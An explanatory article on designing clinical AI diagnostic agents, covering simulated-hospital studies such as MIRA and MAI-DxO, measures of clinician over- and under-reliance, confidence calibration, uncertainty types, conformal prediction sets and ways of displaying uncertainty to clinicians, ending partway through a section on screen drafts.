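# Interaction design for clinical AI agents: showing diagnostic uncertainty, asking for clarification and using clinicians' corrections

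## What a clinical agent does and how its exchange with a clinician can fail

A clinical agent is an AI system that gathers information about a patient over several steps and proposes diagnoses or plans. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, inside software that lets the model search medical records, order tests or write to patients. The clinician and the agent exchange questions, proposals and corrections before anything happens to the patient. Interaction design means deciding what each message contains, when the agent sends it, and who makes the final decision.

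Hospitals used computers to support diagnosis long before AI agents. The first systems applied if-then rules written by experts and produced an alert when a rule's conditions were met. Later ones used statistical models to produce a risk score or a reading of an X-ray. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish agents from these systems by the number of steps they take. The older systems take in data, return one alert or prediction and stop, leaving the clinician to work out what to do next. An agent continues, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

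Their example is a 72-year-old with chest pain, an unclear heart tracing (ECG) and raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A risk model would return a number. The imagined agent drafts a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, usually ranked by probability. Here the candidates are acute coronary syndrome, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. The agent then retrieves guidelines, checks recent scans and blood results, and looks for missing information, such as a clotting test. Finally, it writes an assessment with confidence estimates and suggested next steps.

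Writers do not fully agree on what else an agent needs. Dinc and Ardic organise their account around planning, action, reflection and memory, but a short review by Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional. It also classes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not a capability of the agent. On that view, somebody has to design the oversight because it does not come with the software.

### Two agents in simulated hospitals

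In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) describe MIRA, an agent they built and tested on emergency department cases in a sealed copy of an electronic record. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records. A second language model played each patient and could use only the history in that patient's notes. MIRA has 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them. It takes the history by chat, requests the physical examination, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, and then prescribes, schedules surgery or arranges admission.

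Across 574 cases of eight diseases, MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one 88.9% of the time. The rate was 98.6% for appendicitis (146 of 148 cases) but only 72.4% for pneumonia. For 311 of the cases, physicians were also tested with the same simulated patients and tools. MIRA's accuracy on these cases was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists.

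Those figures come from a test in which every patient had one of eight conditions, a much narrower problem than a waiting room presents. Ferber and colleagues also warn that the public database could have been in the underlying model's training data, so the score may be an upper bound. On the other hand, MIRA ran on a base model that was already outdated, as The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* pointed out, which means the score may understate what a newer model could do. The board-certified physicians requested only 28.3% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with MIRA's 51.1%, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from how people behave in an unfamiliar interface.

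In a separate experiment on 80 constructed cases, a modified version of MIRA had to decide who should stay in hospital, and it erred toward unnecessary admission. It missed nobody who needed admission, but it admitted 6 of the 20 patients with a lung clot who could have gone home.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO deals with harder and rarer cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into stepwise encounters. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which it can do only once. A separate "gatekeeper" model holds the case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request.

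In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five physicians. One lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses, and a third argues against the top one. The remaining two monitor cost and consistency. The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold.

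The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, used newer models and a fairer comparison than the preprint. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases as complex as those in the first set.

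The panel's own contribution is less clear than the headline result suggests. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model alone solved 78.6% of cases at an estimated $7,850 each, and the same model inside MAI-DxO solved 79.9% at $2,397. The panel therefore lowered o3's cost but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, although the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reported that much of the improvement in the *Science* data likewise came from stronger underlying models.

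Both studies were simulations, but Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians. Both studies also compared the agent with doctors without measuring what a doctor does after reading the agent's advice. This second gap is more important for design because doctors and the agent will work together in a hospital that buys such a system.

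### One exchange, step by step

A 55-year-old woman writes to her clinic that she has had a burning pain in her chest for two days. The clinic's agent reads the message first. (The case is invented, and its probabilities are illustrative.)

The exchange begins with intake, when the agent reads the patient's message and record. It can miss a fact at this stage. She may not mention that the pain comes on when she climbs stairs, because nobody has asked her, and the record may list a medicine she stopped taking last year. Simulations understate this problem. MIRA's simulated patient stayed faithful to the documented history in 99.3% of 622 sampled answers, but Ferber and colleagues concede that real patients in an emergency department leave things out and contradict themselves.

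Next the agent forms its differential. It gives reflux (stomach acid rising into the gullet) a probability of 0.70, muscle or rib pain 0.20, and acute coronary syndrome (a threatened or actual heart attack) 0.10. Dangers at this step include premature closure (ending the search as soon as one explanation fits) and anchoring (keeping a first guess after later findings have made it less likely).

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone ordered a series of tests for a nerve disorder, which fitted the weak legs but not the gums, and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. This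 is only one case, and the researchers chose it.

A differential can also fail by leaving out a diagnosis. The three probabilities for the woman with chest pain add up to 1, so a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta each have a probability of zero. This keeps the arithmetic simple in an invented case, but it would be a mistake in a working agent, because a condition with probability zero stays at zero whatever the test results are.

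The agent then asks a question, such as whether the pain starts with effort and eases with rest. It can go wrong by asking something whose answer would not change the plan, by asking so many questions that she gives up, or by asking the clinician for something only the patient knows. It can also skip the question and guess.

Suppose her answer is unclear and the agent proposes an ECG and a troponin test the same day. It does so even though reflux is seven times as likely as a heart problem, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary ECG. The exchange can fail here if the clinician's screen shows only "probable reflux", because the recommendation looks like a mistake without the reason for the tests.

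The clinician has treated this patient's reflux for years, so she corrects the agent's plan by striking out the tests and entering acid-suppressing tablets and a visit next week. This is an override, meaning a clinician's rejection or alteration of what the agent proposed. It may be right, since she may know that the pain matches earlier episodes, or it may be her own premature closure. The agent can fail by dropping a sound concern merely because a clinician objected, or by repeating its advice without taking in what the clinician knows.

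The agent's last step is to act, for example by writing a prescription, making a booking or replying to the patient. The record can end up holding something nobody decided, as when a cancelled test stays on the list or a reply goes out before the clinician has read it. Small errors in the action also matter. When a physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, the most common error was in the route (whether the drug is given by mouth, into a vein or some other way), which was wrong in 15. How many such errors reach a patient depends partly on the agent's level of autonomy, which is how far it may act on a given task without a clinician approving that case.

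Errors at one step carry over to the next, so an exchange can go badly even when each step is usually done well. If each of the six steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would go right in 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74 of exchanges, and about one exchange in four would contain an error. Independence is a simplifying assumption, and a clinician who reads carefully will catch some of the errors. But clinicians do not always read carefully, and sometimes they "correct" something that was already right.

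### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to count them

Over-reliance means accepting the agent's wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct advice. Both are judged in a given case once the correct answer is known. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It often leads to over-reliance, but a clinician can also check wrong advice thoroughly and still find it convincing, or accept correct advice without checking it. Automation bias also includes failing to consider what the machine left out. If the agent's list of possible diagnoses omits a lung clot, a busy clinician may not think of one.

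In a simple measurement of reliance, the clinician writes down a diagnosis, sees the agent's advice, and then gives a final diagnosis. What is often called relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician adopted the agent's advice, out of those where the clinician was wrong at first and the agent was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician rejected the agent's advice, out of those where the clinician was right at first and the agent was wrong. Here are invented counts for 200 cases.

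| Clinician's first diagnosis | Agent's advice | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first rate is 28/40, or 70%, so under-reliance led to 12 wrong diagnoses. The second is 12/20, or 60%, so over-reliance led to 8. The other two rows count toward neither rate because the agent and clinician were both right or both wrong, so choosing between them could not change whether the diagnosis was correct.

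Judged by accuracy alone, the clinicians' use of the advice would look better. They were right in 140 of the 200 cases before the advice and in 160 after it, a gain of ten percentage points. But the agent alone was right in 160 cases, so clinicians who accepted all its advice without reading it would have done equally well, with a first rate of 100% and a second rate of zero. Clinicians who always judged correctly when to accept the advice would have been right in 180.

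A hospital that logs only the number of overrides also cannot tell whether clinicians were right to override the agent. In the first two rows, clinicians rejected the agent's advice 24 times. In 12 of those cases they kept a correct diagnosis, and in the other 12 they rejected a correct one.

Both rates are hard to measure because this requires a known correct diagnosis and a clinician's diagnosis recorded before the advice appears, and routine care seldom provides either. The second rate also gets harder to estimate as agents improve, because there is less wrong advice to study. At MIRA's accuracy on the 311 matched cases, about 38 pieces of advice would be wrong, and the estimate could use only those where the clinician's first diagnosis was correct.

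Perhaps for such reasons, researchers have mostly measured how much clinicians say they trust the system, which is easier. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' own reports, such as survey answers. A clinician can report moderate, sensible trust and still be among the 8 in the table who gave up a correct diagnosis.

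## Estimating how sure the agent is

To judge when to accept the agent's advice, clinicians need a way to tell whether it is probably right or probably wrong. A confidence figure is meant to help with this, but a language model has no built-in measure of whether a diagnosis is true. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers have to derive the figure from that text, from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or from how much the answer changes when they ask again.

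### Ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to estimate how sure a model is of its answer is to ask it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had the model answer a multiple-choice question as an experienced physician, then sent back the question with the model's answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This method needs only one short extra request and works with any commercial model. Another option is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which is closer to what a differential diagnosis needs.

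However, the score is generated text, so it may not reflect whether the answer is right. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on children's wrist X-rays, and the model gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Its average confidence was 90.0 whether it was right or wrong. Newer models still give scores mostly near the top of the scale, as the measurements below show.

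A second method uses token probabilities. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a developer can average or multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the diagnosis. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the probabilities. However, the developer needs access to them, and commercial services may withhold them or return only some.

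Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about a long disease name. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "anticholinergic toxicity", a poisoning by drugs that block certain nerve signals, which the model splits into five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the other four were highly predictable once "Ant" had been generated. The average probability was 0.754, and the diagnosis was wrong. Multiplying the probabilities preserves the effect of the uncertain first token, but it gives long names lower scores and splits the probability between synonyms such as "acid reflux" and "GERD".

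Repeated sampling avoids the problem with synonyms. The developer asks the model the same question many times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when all the answers fall in one group and grows as they spread out. Entropy calculated over these groups is called semantic entropy.

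Suppose ten runs on the woman with chest pain give seven answers that mean reflux, two that mean muscle or rib pain and one that means acute coronary syndrome. The entropy is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three groups. Grouping the answers requires clinical judgment, because software that merges "stable angina" with "heart attack" hides a difference that changes the patient's care that day.

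Running a model repeatedly on the same case takes time and computing. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran four models 20 times on each of 94 quiz cases. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, while 20 took 1,768 seconds (almost half an hour) and used about 128,000 tokens. Running the requests in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of tokens. Around ten runs were enough for stable estimates.

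Agreement between runs shows what the model tends to answer, which may differ from what is likely in the patient. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only nonspecific symptoms such as fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, but flu appeared so often in the model's training data that it answers "flu" nearly every time, and the agreement looks like certainty. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern in the ultrasound cases. Its runs agreed closely, its errors tended to repeat, and majority voting did not make it more accurate.

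Han and colleagues also combined the two signals, multiplying the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A at an average of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AUROC rose from 0.532 with the first stated confidence to 0.826 with the combined score. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.719 to 0.767, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell slightly, from 0.706 to 0.676. The researchers devised the score on the same 94 cases they tested it on, so it needs testing on new ones.

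The last method gives the case to several models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It multiplies the computation needed by the number of models, and a hospital has to approve each one to handle patient data. The models' agreement is more informative when their errors are more independent. If three models are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. If they learned the same mistakes from the same text, the figure could be as high as 20%.

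None of these methods works best in every setting. Ren and colleagues compared 27 variants, each using a single model, on three sets of medical cases, revealing between 1% and 100% of the patient's information. With Llama-3.1, an entropy measure computed from token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.766 on cases from licensing exams and 0.501 on synthetic patient dialogues. Asking the model to state its confidence gave more consistent results. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose almost in step with its accuracy as more information was revealed. However, that result compares averages at six levels of information, so it is weak evidence about any single patient.

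Their own method, MedConf, scores a diagnosis on the evidence for it. It retrieves passages about the proposed disease, has a language model list the expected symptoms, and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted, based on what the patient has said. For example, it scores a diagnosis of appendicitis at only 30 out of 100 when the patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, because several decisive symptoms are missing. On the synthetic dialogues with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. The method still depends on a language model's judgement, though on an easier question, because the model does the marking and sets the final score.

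*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a network of more than 100,000 medical relationships drawn from World Health Organization guidelines. Both methods can look for a gap in the patient's story, which a single number from the model does not show.

### Checking the figure against results

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. To check calibration, a hospital needs past cases with confirmed diagnoses. It groups the agent's answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. Suppose the agent gave 50 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 35 were correct. Its accuracy in that group is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. With only 50 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but even the top of that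 range is below 90%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the errors of all the groups into one number. Each group's error is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. ECE is the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the group's share of all answers. Here are invented figures for 100 diagnoses, with the 50 above as the first row.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
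|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | none |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. This number doesn't show whether each gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence, so a reviewer should also ask for the table or a reliability diagram, which plots the same data with confidence on one axis and accuracy on the other.

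ECE also doesn't measure how well the confidence figure separates correct diagnoses from wrong ones. This agent is right 68 times in 100. If it stated 68% for every patient, its ECE would be zero, but the clinician couldn't tell which diagnoses to doubt. AUROC measures this separation, and the Brier score reflects both separation and calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

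Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. The hospital can replace each confidence figure the agent gives with the accuracy it observed for answers at that figure, so that the agent's "90%" appears as 70%. This does not improve how well the agent ranks its answers. After the correction, the first two rows of the table both read 70%, and the clinician can no longer tell them apart, which is appropriate because they were equally reliable.

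*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a case where better calibration brought no practical gain. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that generates no text and only assigns probabilities to options supplied in advance. On 1,373 exam questions, Jev had an expected calibration error of 0.063, against 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. But when each model answered only the roughly half of the questions on which its confidence was highest, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall, and its confidence scores, though inflated, ranked its answers well enough to make up the difference. To use that ranking, a hospital would have to set the confidence cut-off from its own data, because a cut-off of 0.9 applied to the unadjusted scores let through 93% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, of which 14% were wrong.

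### How well calibrated current models are

The table gives results for confidence that the models stated themselves. For the ultrasound cases it uses the first of the 20 answers.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 medical exam questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | Boie and colleagues |
| | GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | |
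| | GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | |
| 94 ultrasound cases with images | GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | Han and colleagues |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | |
| | GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | |
| 915 difficult published cases | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho |
| 500 questions on research abstracts | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | |
| 1,373 exam questions, some unanswerable | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | |

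Calibration depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model on the exam questions, but its ECE was more than five times as high on the ultrasound cases, where it was right less than half the time. The prompts differed, and 94 cases spread over ten confidence groups give only a rough estimate, but neither is likely to explain so large a difference. Average ECE on the exam questions also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration in one specialty.

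Most of the measured error is overconfidence. GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on every benchmark, and on the last task in the table it gave 180 of its 237 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. The correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162 of that task's questions, but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of them, which accounts for 148 of the 237 errors. It was right on 94.6% of the questions that had a proper answer among the options. Much of its miscalibration therefore came from failing to detect that a question had no answer, and nothing in the prompt indicated that this could happen.

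Some models are underconfident. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) added signs of uncertainty to medical questions and found that GPT-5's confidence stayed slightly below its accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence was too high and hardly changed as the signs grew stronger, and a Mistral model was right about half the time with confidence close to 100%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports an ECE of 0.251 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.083 for Gemini 3 Pro on oral blistering diseases, although their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. With a Brier score that low, Claude can't have made many confident mistakes, so most of the difference between its confidence and its accuracy was probably underconfidence.

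Results for one model can also conflict. GPT-5's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers moderately well in the ultrasound cases, but *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy. A newer model is not necessarily better calibrated. On general research questions outside medicine, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own task, with its own prompt, and again when the vendor changes the model.

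### Missing knowledge and unclear cases

An agent can be 60% confident for two reasons, which call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, such as those left by training on few similar patients. Suppose the woman with chest pain had a rare inherited connective tissue disorder that makes an aortic tear far more likely. An agent trained on few such patients would be unsure, while a specialist reading the same record might not be. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, when the available evidence supports more than one answer. If she describes a burning pain that sometimes comes on the stairs and sometimes after meals, the specialist would be unsure too.

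*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to prescribing. Uncertainty is aleatoric when several treatments have good evidence for a patient and the literature does not clearly favour one. It is epistemic when the patient is unlike those the system has seen. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks therefore call irreducible. That term is misleading at the bedside, because a troponin test might settle the woman's diagnosis even though more training would not.

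The standard way to separate the two compares several models and splits the total entropy:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Suppose two models are choosing between reflux and a heart problem. If both assign 50% to each diagnosis, the combined forecast is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own forecast also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the models don't disagree and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model instead assigns 100% to reflux and the other assigns 100% to a heart problem, the combined forecast is still 50/50, with the same entropy. But each model's own forecast now has zero entropy, so the whole bit comes from disagreement and is epistemic. A clinician who saw only the combined 50% could not distinguish the two cases.

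The formula is hard to apply to large language models. It strictly requires averaging over all the versions of the model that the training data would support, but training more than a few is impractical. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that there is no practical way to compute the disagreement term at this scale and uses an approximation instead. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models because the wording of the prompt also adds variation.

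Tests on controlled questions show the limits of the methods that need less computation. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 confidence methods on five models, using 539 general-knowledge questions written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Each method was scored on how well it picked out the answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. All 16 scored lower on questions with several valid answers than on single-answer questions. Stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262, and semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429.

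Questions with several valid answers made the models look less sure than they should have been, while vague questions made them look more sure. The second error is more dangerous in a clinic, where an incomplete patient history could produce a confident diagnosis. The test used general questions, and its newest model was GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect in a current clinical agent is unknown.

Methods aimed at one kind of uncertainty do better. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect vague questions, such as "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" from someone who doesn't mention their age, other illnesses or kind of pain. They had a language model rewrite clear exam questions into vague ones and recorded the internal activity of four open models as each read both versions. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on this activity to tell the versions apart.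 The probe runs before the model answers and needs no repeated sampling. Its AUROC was on average 49% higher than that of the comparison methods.

The probe works only where the developer can read the model's internals, which excludes most commercial models. It was also trained on questions made vague on purpose. The training examples did not include a different kind of ambiguity, in which a complete and clearly written record still fits two diseases.

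*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model built from the start to keep epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate. Only its epistemic score was higher when the model was wrong. But its aleatoric score tracked human disagreement only where the training data recorded how people had disagreed, which medical records seldom do. An agent's label of "ambiguous case" or "outside my experience" is therefore a hypothesis for the clinician to check, and is too unreliable to determine the agent's next step on its own.

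### Prediction sets

An agent can also express uncertainty by giving a longer list of possible diagnoses. A prediction set is a list built to contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. The most common way to build one is split conformal prediction, which leaves the model unchanged and uses past cases to set the probability cut-off for including a diagnosis. This method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities lead to long lists.

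The hospital sets aside, say, 99 cases that have confirmed diagnoses and were not used to train the model. For each case, it computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the agent gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient has reflux and the agent gave reflux a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.30. The hospital then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and, for a 90% target, takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.

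If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. Her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th smallest calibration score. Whenever it does, her set includes the true diagnosis. The 90% is an average over both patients and possible batches of calibration cases. With a cut-off from one particular batch of 99, long-run coverage will usually be within about six percentage points of 90%.

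In the running case, the agent gave reflux 0.70, muscle or rib pain 0.20 and acute coronary syndrome 0.10. The cut-off is 0.15, so the set includes reflux and muscle or rib pain but omits acute coronary syndrome. The method is still working as intended, because its guarantee holds on average across patients and allows most or all of the errors to fall on those with a rare and dangerous disease. If 30 of every 1,000 such patients have acute coronary syndrome, the sets could miss all 30 and still contain the right diagnosis for up to 970 patients, well above the target.

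With a 95% target, the hospital would use the 95th smallest score. If that score were 0.92, the cut-off would drop to 0.08 and the coronary syndrome would enter the set, but many unlikely diagnoses would also enter other patients' sets. The hospital could also calibrate each dangerous disease separately, using only patients who had it, so that the 90% target applies to them as a group. A 99% target would require at least 99 confirmed cases of that disease, which a small hospital may not have.

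*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps two sets of probabilities, one for the main diagnosis and one for which alternatives should stay on the list. The agent weights omitted diagnoses by severity, then uses conformal calibration to correct the estimated risk of stopping. This guarantee also holds only on average across cases.

Any cut-off above zero excludes a diagnosis that the agent never considered. In the running case, a clot in the lung has probability zero and so a score of 1. If the true diagnosis were missing from the agent's list in more than a tenth of the calibration cases, the 90th smallest score would also be 1, and the set would have to include every disease.

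### When the patients change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to have arrived in any order. In practice, the new patient should not differ systematically from the calibration patients.

Suppose the hospital calibrated the agent at a general clinic and then installs it in an emergency department, where 20% of patients with this kind of pain have a coronary syndrome. If the agent still gives the syndrome a probability of 0.10 for each patient who has it, all of those patients' prediction sets will omit it, and coverage cannot exceed 80%, even if the screen shows a higher figure.

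Measured failures can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested prediction sets for models that detect chronic kidney disease. The sets were meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time. Coverage was 97% on data from the original source but fell to between 22% and 25% on hospital patients from MIMIC, the collection that also supplied MIRA's cases. For two of the models, at least 99% of the MIMIC sets contained a single answer, which looks decisive, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

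The assumption can fail even when the agent stays in the same hospital. A cut-off calibrated on complete records does not hold when the agent has read only the patient's first message, because its probabilities differ when it has less evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate a separate correction for each turn of the conversation. A new model version or a rewritten prompt also changes the scores, so the hospital then has to calibrate again.

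Some statistical methods partly correct for a change of population. The method in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and it maintained coverage better than the standard procedure on a general exam benchmark. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of patient groups, using a classifier that estimates which group each patient belongs to. Neither method can help with kinds of patients absent from the calibration data.

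The simpler safeguard is to keep counting how often the set contains the diagnosis that is eventually confirmed. A fall from 97% to 22% would show up within a few dozen patients. If the set only occasionally left out a coronary syndrome, the problem would take far longer to notice, and the hospital would learn of it only if somebody followed up the patients the agent had reassured.

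## Showing uncertainty to the clinician

A well-calibrated figure can still mislead a clinician. For the woman with chest pain, the agent estimates that reflux is the most likely cause, but that there is a 10% chance of a heart problem that could kill her. A screen that shows only "reflux, 70%" omits the possible heart problem. Designers therefore have to choose which part of the estimate to show and how to show it. Both choices can affect how often clinicians follow the agent when it is right and when it is wrong.

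### Six display formats

The table shows the running case in six formats, with invented entries.

| Format | What the clinician would see |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Reflux, 70% |
| Words | Reflux probable |
| Colour | Reflux, with an orange marker |
| Ranked differential | Reflux 70%, muscle or rib pain 20%, acute coronary syndrome 10% |
| Competing options with evidence | Reflux: burning pain, years of reflux. Acute coronary syndrome: chest pain at 55, link with effort unclear |
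| Patient data only | Age 55, burning chest pain for two days, current medicines, no recent ECG. No diagnosis proposed |

A percentage is the easiest format to check, because a hospital can compare it with how often the agent turned out to be right. It also allows simple rules, such as reviewing any diagnosis below 80% more closely. But a percentage for one diagnosis doesn't show what the alternatives are. If the agent gives a diagnosis 70%, the other 30% could be rib pain, which can wait, or a heart attack, which needs immediate treatment.

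Words such as "probable" are quick to read and resemble what clinicians write in their own notes. However, "probable" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, so a hospital that uses such words should define the probability range each one stands for.

Some mammography software already reports its level of suspicion in words. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied a program that labels each breast from "no findings" to "high suspicion" and marks the suspicious area. Ten radiology residents read 112 examinations without the program, then reread them four weeks later with its label and their own earlier answers visible. They changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their stated confidence about twice as often, in 19.2%. No group reread the images without the program,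 so some of these changes may have come simply from reading them a second time.

A colour takes the least time to read but carries the least information. It suits a clinician who only needs to know whether to look more closely. Designers also need to define what the colour means, because it can stand for the agent's confidence or for the danger to the patient. For the woman with chest pain, a fairly confident diagnosis of reflux might be shown in a reassuring colour, although the chance of a heart attack should be shown in red.

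A ranked differential shows the alternatives and is the format closest to how doctors already reason. The list is usually ordered by probability, which puts the coronary syndrome last, where a small window may cut it off. Ordering by urgency would put it first, but a clinician who expects the most likely diagnosis at the top could misread the list unless the screen labels the order.

Competing diagnoses shown with their evidence take the longest to read, but they let the clinician compare the agent's reasons with what she knows. If the agent counts "years of reflux" in favour of reflux and she remembers that this pain feels different to the patient, she can see where the agent's reasoning fails. However, evidence persuades people even when the conclusion is wrong.

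Showing only the patient's data avoids suggesting a wrong diagnosis, but the clinician also loses any help the agent could have given. The screen needs a line explaining why there is no recommendation, because otherwise the clinician may think the software has failed or that nothing is wrong with the patient.

### Two screens for one patient

Here are two drafts of what the clinician might see for the woman with chest pain. Both rest on the same invented estimates, and both propose the same tests. The short screen gives the top diagnosis and the plan:

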